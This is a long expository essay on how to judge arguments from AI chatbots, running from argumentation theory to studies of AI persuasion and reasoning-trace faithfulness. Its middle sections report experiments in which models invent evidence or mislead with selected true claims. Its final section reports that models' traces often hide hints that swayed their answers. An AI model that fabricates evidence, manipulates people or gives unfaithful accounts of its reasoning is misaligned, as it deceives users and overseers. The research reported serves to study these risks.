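The philosopher Trudy Govier proposed tests that an argument can pass or fail. According to Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, an argument is cogent if it meets three conditions:

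- Its premises are acceptable, meaning that its audience can rationally accept them.
- They are relevant to the conclusion.
- Together they give sufficient grounds for it.

The chatbot's argument does fairly well on all three tests, as long as the woman's knee resembles those in the trials. If the chatbot kept both premises but concluded that nobody should ever have this operation, the premises would be as acceptable as before, and they would still be relevant because they concern how well the operation works. But they would not be sufficient, because the sham-surgery trial excluded people with injuries or locking knees.

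Sufficiency is the hardest test to pass. Irrelevant premises can't be sufficient, but relevant ones often aren't either.

Govier points out that a cogent argument can have a false conclusion. Its premises may be acceptable but false, and new information may undermine the support they give. Two cogent arguments can therefore support opposite conclusions. Partly for this reason, the philosopher Ralph Johnson wanted arguers to answer objections and address alternative positions, as well as give good premises.

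Govier thought it was important to answer objections but unrealistic to require a reply to every one. Arguers have to choose which objections deserve a reply. By that standard, the chatbot should mention the surgeons who still see many patients benefit, but it can ignore someone who believes in copper bracelets.

### Walton's questions for an expert

The philosopher Douglas Walton studied argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning. Each comes with critical questions that expose its usual weak points. In the scheme for expert opinion, a source is an expert in some subject, the source asserts a claim within that subject, and so the claim is plausibly true. The woman reasons this way if she accepts the chatbot's advice because the chatbot knows a lot about medicine. She could put the scheme's six questions to it as follows:

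1. **Expertise:** How credible is the source as an expert? She could look for independent tests that compare this model with doctors.
2. **Field:** Is it an expert in the field the claim belongs to? A high score on a medical exam may not carry over to choosing a treatment for one person's knee.
3. **Opinion:** What exactly did it assert? It recommended trying therapy first and never claimed that surgery wouldn't help her.
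4. **Trustworthiness:** Is it reliable as a source? If its advice changes when she sounds eager for surgery, it isn't.
5. **Consistency:** Do other experts agree? The European and American orthopedic societies also recommend trying therapy first.
6. **Backup evidence:** Does the assertion rest on evidence? She can check that both trials exist and found what the chatbot reports.

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, argues that people do better to question experts than to accept or reject their opinions on trust alone. He admits that this is hard. Experts benefit from a halo effect, and a layperson who challenges one can seem presumptuous. (People may find it less awkward to challenge a chatbot.)

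The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objects that arguments from expert opinion are weak even when their premises are true, citing evidence that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi considers only the bare form of the argument, "an expert says it, so it's true," and leaves out the further premises that the critical questions add. That reply is convincing only if experts who do well on the critical questions are right more often than those who do badly. This is an empirical question, and the answer could be different for AI systems than for people.

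Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, arrives at a similar list by asking when someone should defer to an AI that is generally more reliable than she is. Lange would have her withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
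- She has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The first three match Walton's questions about field, trustworthiness and consistency. The fourth is a useful addition, because the woman could hear reassuring answers to all six of Walton's questions and still get bad advice if she never mentioned the tennis match.

### Rules for the whole exchange

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, of the University of Amsterdam, developed pragma-dialectics, which covers both the arguments people make and how they conduct the exchange. Their ideal is a critical discussion with four stages. The parties identify their disagreement, settle their roles and starting points, argue, and then decide whether the defense succeeded.

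*Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, by van Eemeren and Garssen, gives the ten rules for such a discussion and treats every breach as a fallacy because it hinders resolving the disagreement. The table shows how a chatbot could break each rule while discussing the woman's knee.

| Rule | A breach by the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Freedom: don't stop the other party from stating or doubting a position | It calls her irresponsible for doubting its advice |
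| Burden of proof: defend your position if asked | It tells her to prove that surgery would help |
| Standpoint: attack only positions the other party has taken | She asks whether surgery might help later, and it argues against having surgery now |
| Relevance: defend a position with arguments that bear on it | It lists the benefits of exercise for the heart |
| Unexpressed premise: take responsibility for your own unstated premises, and don't invent the other party's | It denies having assumed that her knee resembles those in the trial |
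| Starting point: don't misrepresent what both parties accept | It treats the cause of her tear as agreed, though she never mentioned it |
| Validity: reasoning presented as conclusive must be logically valid | It tells her the trial proves that surgery can't help her |
| Argument scheme: otherwise, use a suitable pattern of argument correctly | It generalizes from one patient's recovery |
| Concluding: give up a position after a failed defense, and give up doubts after a conclusive one | It learns of the tennis injury and repeats its advice unchanged |
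| Usage: avoid unclear or ambiguous wording | It calls surgery "not recommended" without naming who advises against it |

Some breaches of the rules don't show in the final answer. If the chatbot drops sound advice because the woman sounds disappointed, and then writes a tidy case for surgery, someone who read only that case might find little wrong with it. The rules also apply to the woman, who shouldn't keep raising a doubt that the chatbot has fully answered.

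Following the rules doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. Van Eemeren and Garssen say people break the concluding rule when they call a position absolutely true merely because someone has defended it successfully.

### Working out which arguments stand

A judge who faces many arguments and counterarguments may lose track of which ones still stand. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to calculate this. He defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which; the framework does not include their content.

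An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments S if S defends it, meaning that S contains an attacker of every argument that attacks it. A cautious reasoner starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument that these defend, and keeps adding the arguments that the enlarged set defends until there are none left to add. Dung calls the result the grounded extension.

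Take three arguments about the knee:

- **A:** She should try physical therapy first, because the operation did no better in trials.
- **B:** The sham-surgery trial excluded injuries, and she twisted her knee playing tennis, so the argument doesn't cover her. (B attacks A.)
- **C:** Her scan shows a worn meniscus, so the tear came from wear and not from tennis. (C attacks B.)

F(S) is the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S, and ∅ is the empty set. Nothing attacks C, so F(∅) = {C}. Only B attacks A, and C attacks B, so F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again adds no arguments, so the advice to try therapy is accepted and the objection about tennis is rejected.

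Now suppose a surgeon adds a fourth argument:

- **D:** A worn meniscus can also tear in a twist, so the scan doesn't show what caused the tear. (D attacks C.)

The calculation now begins with F(∅) = {D}. D defends B by attacking C, so F({D}) = {B, D}, and the process stops. The advice is no longer accepted, although nothing about the woman's knee has changed.

The grounded extension contains the arguments that survive the attacks on the list. The calculation treats every listed attack as valid and includes no others, so the result would be the same if D were medically false, or if someone knew a decisive reply to D but hadn't added it.

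Dung's own example shows the limitation. It illustrates a principle he sums up with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." Two people from countries at war argue about whose government is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the second's government doesn't recognize his, and the second replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then calls the second's government a terrorist government and gets no answer. Both of his arguments end up in the grounded extension, though nobody has examined whether the accusation is true.

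When two arguments attack each other and no other arguments are involved, the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that don't attack one another and can defend all their members. In this case there are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments. If the woman knew only that one specialist defends the operation and another rejects it, she couldn't use the calculation to decide whom to believe.

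### AI that sets out its arguments

Some researchers want AI systems to present arguments as a graph that people can inspect and change. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a language model writes the arguments and links each to its source text, and a separate program calculates which ones to accept. In the paper's example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats well. A physician adds that this patient has a contraindication, a reason not to take the drug. The program recalculates and may reverse the recommendation.

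*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the AI rank several options, with evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one. It cites studies in which people shown a recommendation with an explanation either relied on it too much or dismissed it without enough thought.

Their graphs include links for support as well as attack, and each argument and link has a weight between 0 and 1. In a simplified medical example, every argument starts at 0.5 and every link has a weight of 1. The calculation gives antiviral drugs and antibiotics a strength of 0.40 each, and a bronchodilator 0.31. These strengths are not the chances that the treatments will work, and different starting weights could change the ranking.

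One principle from Yin and colleagues is that extra supporting evidence must never lower an option's rank. This is sensible if the evidence is new, but a language model could split one trial into three supporting arguments and make an option look stronger than it is. Someone would have to notice the duplication and merge the arguments.

Both papers are proposals, and neither shows that people judge better with such graphs. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting the arguments might take longer than working alone, and how easily people would find the mistakes. The physician in their example knows about contraindications, but the woman could add argument B to her chatbot's graph only if she knew that the cause of her tear mattered.

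### Scoring AI models on their defenses

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used Walton's questions and Govier's tests to score AI models themselves. Their study, from September, put 200 moral dilemmas without a clearly preferred answer to nine models. It had four steps:

1. A model gave a verdict on a dilemma, with its reasons.
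2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argumentation scheme in those reasons and adapted its critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answered the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately scored this defense on Govier's tests, both answer by answer and as a whole.

The judges marked each criterion as not met, partly met or fully met, which counted as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives each model's average and the share of its scored defenses that failed at least one criterion.

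| Model | Average score | Failed at least one criterion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% |

The models' answers were rarely off topic. Average scores for individual answers ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 for relevance and from 0.72 to 0.98 for acceptability, but only from 0.44 to 0.76 for grounds. Llama's result is partly an artifact, because it often didn't follow the required answer format.

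Claude's failures came mostly from hedging. Across all models, defenses with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds but used words such as "might" and "could" more often. Only 2.1% of defenses contradicted or abandoned the original argument. More often, a model narrowed its claim when questioned. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasion.

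They ran the procedure separately on the reasoning before each verdict and the justification after it. For the eight models with readable reasoning, the defense of the reasoning scored slightly higher, by less than 0.04 on every criterion. This may be partly because a model defending its reasoning had access to both texts, while one defending its justification had access only to the justification. Each of the eight also used a different main scheme in its reasoning than in its justification on at least a fifth of the dilemmas.

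No one knows how closely the AI judges agree with people. The two judges agreed on whether there was any failure for 89.6% of defenses, and human reviewers settled the other 352. Nobody checked the cases where the judges agreed, so both could have made the same mistake without anyone noticing.

The judges' agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because failures were rare. If each judge had failed 18% of defenses at random, roughly the overall failure rate, they would have agreed about 70% of the time. They disagreed on 29% of Claude's defenses and 30% of Llama's, where most failures occurred. Both judges were also among the models tested, although GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defenses about as harshly as Claude did.

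### Where the standards conflict

Hedging can improve an argument by one standard and weaken it by another. Toulmin treats a qualifier as a normal part of an argument, and by his standard a chatbot that changes "you should" to "you should, unless the tear came from an injury" has improved its argument. In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, the same change could lower a model's score if the model made it in reply to a critical question. A judge deciding what to do about her knee should prefer the narrower claim, provided it is still informative.

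Theorists also disagree about whether premises have to be true. Suppose the chatbot invents a trial. If it has been reliable so far and the woman has no reason for suspicion, the premise might still be acceptable to her in Govier's sense. In *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy*, Allen (2013) contends that a theory could require a good argument to have true premises. For the argument to be good for a particular audience, that audience would also have to be justified in accepting the premises as true. By this standard, the argument fails because the trial is invented, even if the woman did nothing wrong in believing it. Allen's requirement is suited to judging whether the answer is well supported, and Govier's to judging whether the woman is being reasonable.

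Walton's question of whether a source is trustworthy is hard to reconcile with pragma-dialectics. Van Eemeren and Garssen teach students to set aside an arguer's deeper motives and look only at what the arguer has publicly committed to. A person who judges a chatbot's argument this way doesn't have to guess what the chatbot "really" believes, but she still has to ask whether it is trustworthy, because it may have left something out.

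The theories differ even on the purpose of arguing. In pragma-dialectics, the aim is to resolve a difference of opinion, while Lumer (2026) holds that the standard aim of an argument is to lead someone to a justified belief. Two parties could follow all ten pragma-dialectical rules and resolve their disagreement by reasoning from a starting point that both accept without evidence. Lumer's aim is the better guide for someone judging an AI's answer, because that person isn't trying to reach an agreement with the chatbot.

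### Whether untrained people can apply them

These standards may be of little use to people who have never studied them. Govier describes a study in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 70 about what causes unemployment, failure at school and reoffending by former prisoners. Between 30 and 40% couldn't describe a position different from their own, and half couldn't name an objection to their own view. People who can't think of objections will struggle to fill in Toulmin's rebuttal or to add attacks to a graph.

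However, recognizing a bad move may be easier than thinking of an objection. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) reports an experiment on ordinary people's norms. In it, 70 Dutch high school students with no special training in argumentation read short dialogues and rated the last reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Sound replies averaged almost 5.7. The students found it unreasonable when speakers refused to defend their own position and told the other person to prove the opposite. As the theory does, they made an exception for people who denied an accusation and couldn't prove their innocence.

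These dialogues were only two turns long, and the refusals were blunt. Chatbots seldom refuse to give reasons, so their readers more often have to decide whether the reasons are sufficient. Hoffmann and Catrambone try to make this easier with eight criteria for identifying bad arguments and instructions for applying them.

The objection is strongest for sufficiency, because judging it takes knowledge of the subject as well as of argument. A person without medical training can see that a trial of knee surgery is relevant to her knee. But she can't see that it isn't enough unless she knows which patients the researchers left out and why that matters. The AI judges in the study by Henselmans and colleagues also disagreed most about this test. They disagreed about failures of grounds in 2 to 3.7% of individual answers, but about failures of relevance at most 0.1% of the time.

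## What makes AI arguments convincing, and whether truth has an advantage

An argument can convince people without giving them good reason to believe its conclusion. A chatbot might persuade the woman with the painful knee to have surgery by describing patients who recovered well and leaving out the sham-surgery trial. People would have some protection against such arguments if falsehoods were harder to argue for than truths.

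Truth has an advantage if an AI shifts people's beliefs further when it argues for a truth than when the same AI argues for a falsehood. Researchers measure this shift in experiments by comparing people's beliefs before and after a conversation with the AI, or by comparing their beliefs with those of people who had no such conversation. In most of the experiments below, a single AI makes its case, and only the person it is trying to persuade answers it.

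### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which left room for their belief to rise or fall, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing with an AI instructed to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false, and rated their belief again.

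One of the experiments used GPT-4o with its safety guardrails removed, and another used the standard version. Neither detected a difference between arguing for a theory and arguing against it. A third experiment used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results for three of these models.

| Model | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall in belief when told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
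|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |

On average across these models, belief moved about 20 points in each direction. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, promoted the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations in which it was told to, and usually argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was told to convince of the theory.

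Truth had an advantage in some respects. Very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a theory than for it. Participants who read a correction of the AI's false claims straight after the conversation typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. However, a correction can only help if somebody knows which claims were false and reaches the reader in time.

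### Misleading people with accurate claims

In the remaining experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate, truthful claims. Its arguments against conspiracy theories worked as well as before, but its arguments for them became much weaker.

This was partly because the model failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often drifted into arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as it was without the instruction.

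The rest of the effect shows how far an AI can mislead people with true statements, a practice called paltering. It can dwell on suggestive facts, leave out context or put true claims side by side to imply something false. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where a reader checking each claim would have found little wrong. Arguing for a theory still raised belief in these conversations by 10.7 points with the unguarded model, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 with the model told to be accurate.

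Truth can have an advantage, but in these experiments that advantage came mainly from limits on what the AI would say. Participants showed little sign of resisting falsehoods more than truths.

### What people would say in public

Participants in the experiment with the newer models also wrote a mock social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion of participants who would post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

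Arguing for the theory had a much smaller effect. The share of people who would post in its favor rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant. The share did not clearly change with Gemini. The difference between the two kinds of conversation persisted even among people whose private belief had not moved toward the AI's position.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, people may judge an argument more strictly when they have to endorse its conclusion publicly. But conspiracy theories are disreputable, so posting against one is socially safe whether or not the theory is true. The participants may have been trying to avoid embarrassment more than falsehood. An experiment could separate these explanations by including false claims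 that are socially acceptable and true claims that are embarrassing to share.

### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Most quiz questions don't have this problem because neither answer is disreputable. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for persuading quiz takers. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, and the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help, and they were not allowed to search the web.

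Some quiz takers worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions. Both models date from 2024. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Persuader | Working alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
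| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. This gap overstates truth's advantage, because people working alone already got about 70% of answers right. Compared with that baseline, Claude did slightly more harm than good.

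Even that comparison is not quite fair, because there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Odds are one way to allow for this. People working alone gave about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one. Claude raised this to 4.7 when it argued for the truth and lowered it to 1.2 when it argued for the falsehood. Truth had no real advantage on this measure, since Claude roughly doubled the odds in one case and halved them in the other.

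Another measure is the share of wrong and right answers that changed. In net terms, Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 22% of the right ones, which favors truth. But people who answer correctly often know the answer, so they have more reason to hold out than people who answer wrongly and may be guessing. The advantage could therefore come from what people already knew, rather than from being better at recognizing a good argument.

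Someone who can't tell whether Claude is right would score better with its advice only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. For DeepSeek, the figure is about 68%. Both figures assume that the effects in the table would hold at any mix of right and wrong advice.

Quiz takers' agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question as the quiz went on, while their agreement with its right answers showed no clear decline. Liu and colleagues also found that quiz takers went along with Claude less often after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right one. The rate fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no such drop when the persuader was human.

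Catching an AI in a mistake thus gave people some protection against its later mistakes. But to catch one, people must already know some of the answers, and the woman asking about her knee may not know any.

### How much an AI can say

These experiments leave open what makes AI persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far, from 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about ten UK policy positions. Such positions aren't simply true or false, so the results can't show whether truth has an advantage, but they help explain why it might not.

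Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a written conversation. They weren't told whether their partner was human. Compared with people who had chatted about a non-political subject, AI moved them by about 13 points. The human persuaders had less effect:

- Randomly chosen laypeople moved them 4.7 points.
- Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved them 6.9 points.
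- The best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants moved them 7.2 points.
- Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them 8.3 points.

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then had eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but an increase that small could have been due to chance, and the AI stayed about 4 points ahead.

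Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then limited the AI to replies of about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues think this is because the slowed AI could say less. It made about 12 claims per conversation that a fact-checker could test, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of these claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. These two ratings fell almost twice as far as ratings of how much participants enjoyed the conversation or felt understood.

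The number of checkable claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. After coaching, the debaters made only four or five such claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed AI, but were just as persuasive. Either their claims were better chosen or something else made up the difference. The averages of 13 groups also can't prove that claims cause persuasion, and slowing the AI changed the pace of the conversation as well as its content.

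Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a study of 19 models and more than 42,000 UK participants. Models that included more factual claims were more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, gives a plausible reason for this: a model pushed to produce more and more facts will run out of good ones.

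### Whether being moved by more information is a fault

Someone who learns ten relevant facts usually has more reason to change her mind than someone who learns two. If AI persuades people by telling them more, they might be responding to evidence as they should.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person. Being persuaded for either reason would be sensible if the claims are true. But people might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which is a mistake when the arguments come from an AI.

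Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have knee surgery, and a friend who spent an evening reading about it gives her 12 reasons to have it. The number of reasons is some evidence for surgery, because her friend would probably have found fewer if the case were weak. A chatbot instructed to argue for surgery would come up with 12 reasons even if the case were weak, so the number is no evidence and she can learn only from the content of the reasons.

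To learn from a persuader's claims, people need some idea of which are true, and participants in the policy conversations seemed to have almost none. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

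The conspiracy experiments showed that true claims can mislead if the speaker has picked them to support one side. A reader can allow for this if she knows that the AI is arguing for one side. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them, but readers may not be able to tell the two apart.

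It is reasonable to be persuaded by information, but it is a mistake to give weight to claims without asking whether they are true, or whether an AI arguing the other side could have produced just as many. People have little chance to ask either question about 37 claims in a conversation of around 14 minutes.

### Polish, warmth and confidence

AI also writes well, and people may mistake good writing for good reasoning. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by entering Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, which included clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

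The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. If raters had rewarded polish much more than substance, it should have won more often. But the same people rated both qualities, so the model's polish might also have raised its scores for substance.

Fluency can offset the effect of mistakes on users' ratings of a chatbot. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Users may have penalized the errors but rewarded the fluency about as much. This makes user ratings a less reliable way to tell which chatbot is accurate, since developers can improve a chatbot's style without improving its answers.

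A friendly manner seems to have a similar effect. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that warmth made people agree more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Some users always checked the answers, and others never did. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes research in which a more conversational chatbot weakened people's usual suspicion of machines, even when its information was absurdly wrong.

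Such effects are hard to separate from those of content, because AI usually differs from people in both at once. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 also used longer words, agreed with people more often and gave more practical help, such as the names of vegan brands. Any of these differences might have made it more persuasive.

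The evidence on confident wording is mixed. In the quiz, Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than the human persuaders did, and Liu and colleagues estimate that this accounted for about 1.5 points of its roughly 8-point advantage in persuasiveness. In the policy conversations, AI used fewer such words than people did but was still more persuasive. Confident wording may help in a short exchange about a trivia question and matter less in a conversation with time for dozens of claims.

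### Arguing back less

How convincing an argument is also depends on what the listener does with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view.

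People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, participants said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed in advance. They saw little point in trying to convince it, so they didn't look for objections.

In a study reported by MIT Sloan, Boston Consulting Group employees challenged a model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they pushed, the harder the model defended its original answer. But a person can gain from arguing back even if the AI never changes its answer, because looking for an objection might lead her to notice, for example, that a trial left out people with injuries like hers.

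The effect of believing that one's partner is an AI probably depends on the topic. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that, in an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, an AI could talk participants out of conspiracy theories whether they thought it was a human or a machine. An ADL report attributes this kind of persuasion mainly to the facts the AI presents. Few facts are relevant to deciding when to exercise, so people's willingness to object may matter more there. Being told that a partner is AI also can't explain AI's lead in the policy conversations, because nobody told participants who was AI, though some may have guessed.

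Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI also discourages objections simply by writing so much so quickly. But they point out that opinions people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, and AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did.

### The case that people are not gullible

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than many believe. They compare what they hear with what they already think, consider the reasons and judge whether to trust the speaker. When these checks fail, he says, people more often reject something true than accept something false. On this view, propaganda and advertising mostly fail unless the audience already wanted to hear the message.

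He and other researchers have also shown that a good argument can persuade people. In one puzzle they have used, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people reply that there is no way to know, because the puzzle doesn't say whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Many people who got the puzzle wrong change their minds when they read this argument.

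Conspiracy believers were more open to evidence than many psychologists had expected. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI answer 2,190 believers with evidence about the particular theory each of them held, and their belief fell by about 20%. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters much more than researchers had thought, as long as it addresses what people believe. Costello said in a Carnegie Mellon University article that the results are cause for optimism about people's willingness to change their minds when they see good arguments.

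The later experiments make that optimism harder to sustain. The AI that promoted conspiracy theories also offered evidence about the particular theory each person had in mind, and it was about as persuasive. People can be open to arguments without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Linda puzzle contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, so a bad argument for the wrong answer would probably fail. To check a claim about a government document or a medical trial, the reader needs a source that she may never look at. Mercier's account fits both cases if people judge arguments by what they already know, since in the second case they don't know enough.

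People often resisted the AI's arguments, though. Quiz takers chose the right answer more than half the time even when Claude argued for the wrong one. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people stayed partly anchored to their first opinions after repeated arguments from AI. Some people were also much easier to persuade than others. In the conspiracy experiments, the gap in belief between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it was 39.1 points for the most easily moved quarter of participants and 17.5 points for the least easily moved quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users of AI were more resistant.

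Simon adds that anyone who wants to use AI to influence the public will find it much harder to get people's attention than to persuade them. Researchers pay participants to have a conversation that most people would never start with a political campaign. That difficulty is less reassuring about chatbots that people choose to consult. The woman with the painful knee is already paying attention, and she has no settled opinion to rely on.

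Most of the effect on opinions also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But people may act before the effect fades. In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

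## What explanations and reasoning traces tell a reader

Most of the AI persuaders in those experiments had instructions to win people over. An ordinary chatbot gives reasons without being told to persuade, and readers can take those reasons as a case for the answer or as an account of how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations as at least somewhat accurate accounts of how it reached its answers, often because the text went step by step or cited a source. Three others strongly rejected that view.

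The woman with the painful knee can't determine whether the cited trials actually led the chatbot to recommend physical therapy by reading its explanation more carefully, because the answer depends on how the chatbot produced the recommendation.

### Whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on to reach its answer. A faithful trace can still be invalid, as when a model multiplies two numbers incorrectly and writes down that incorrect multiplication. A trace can also be valid without being faithful, for example when the model copies the user's guess and then writes a flawless derivation of it.

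Researchers can't directly observe what a model relied on, so they change something, such as the prompt, and see how the answer changes. In one widely used test, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

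Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Across the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that pushed the model to agree with the user. So if the woman's dread of surgery swayed her chatbot, that influence might well not appear in its trace. Earlier research that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025.

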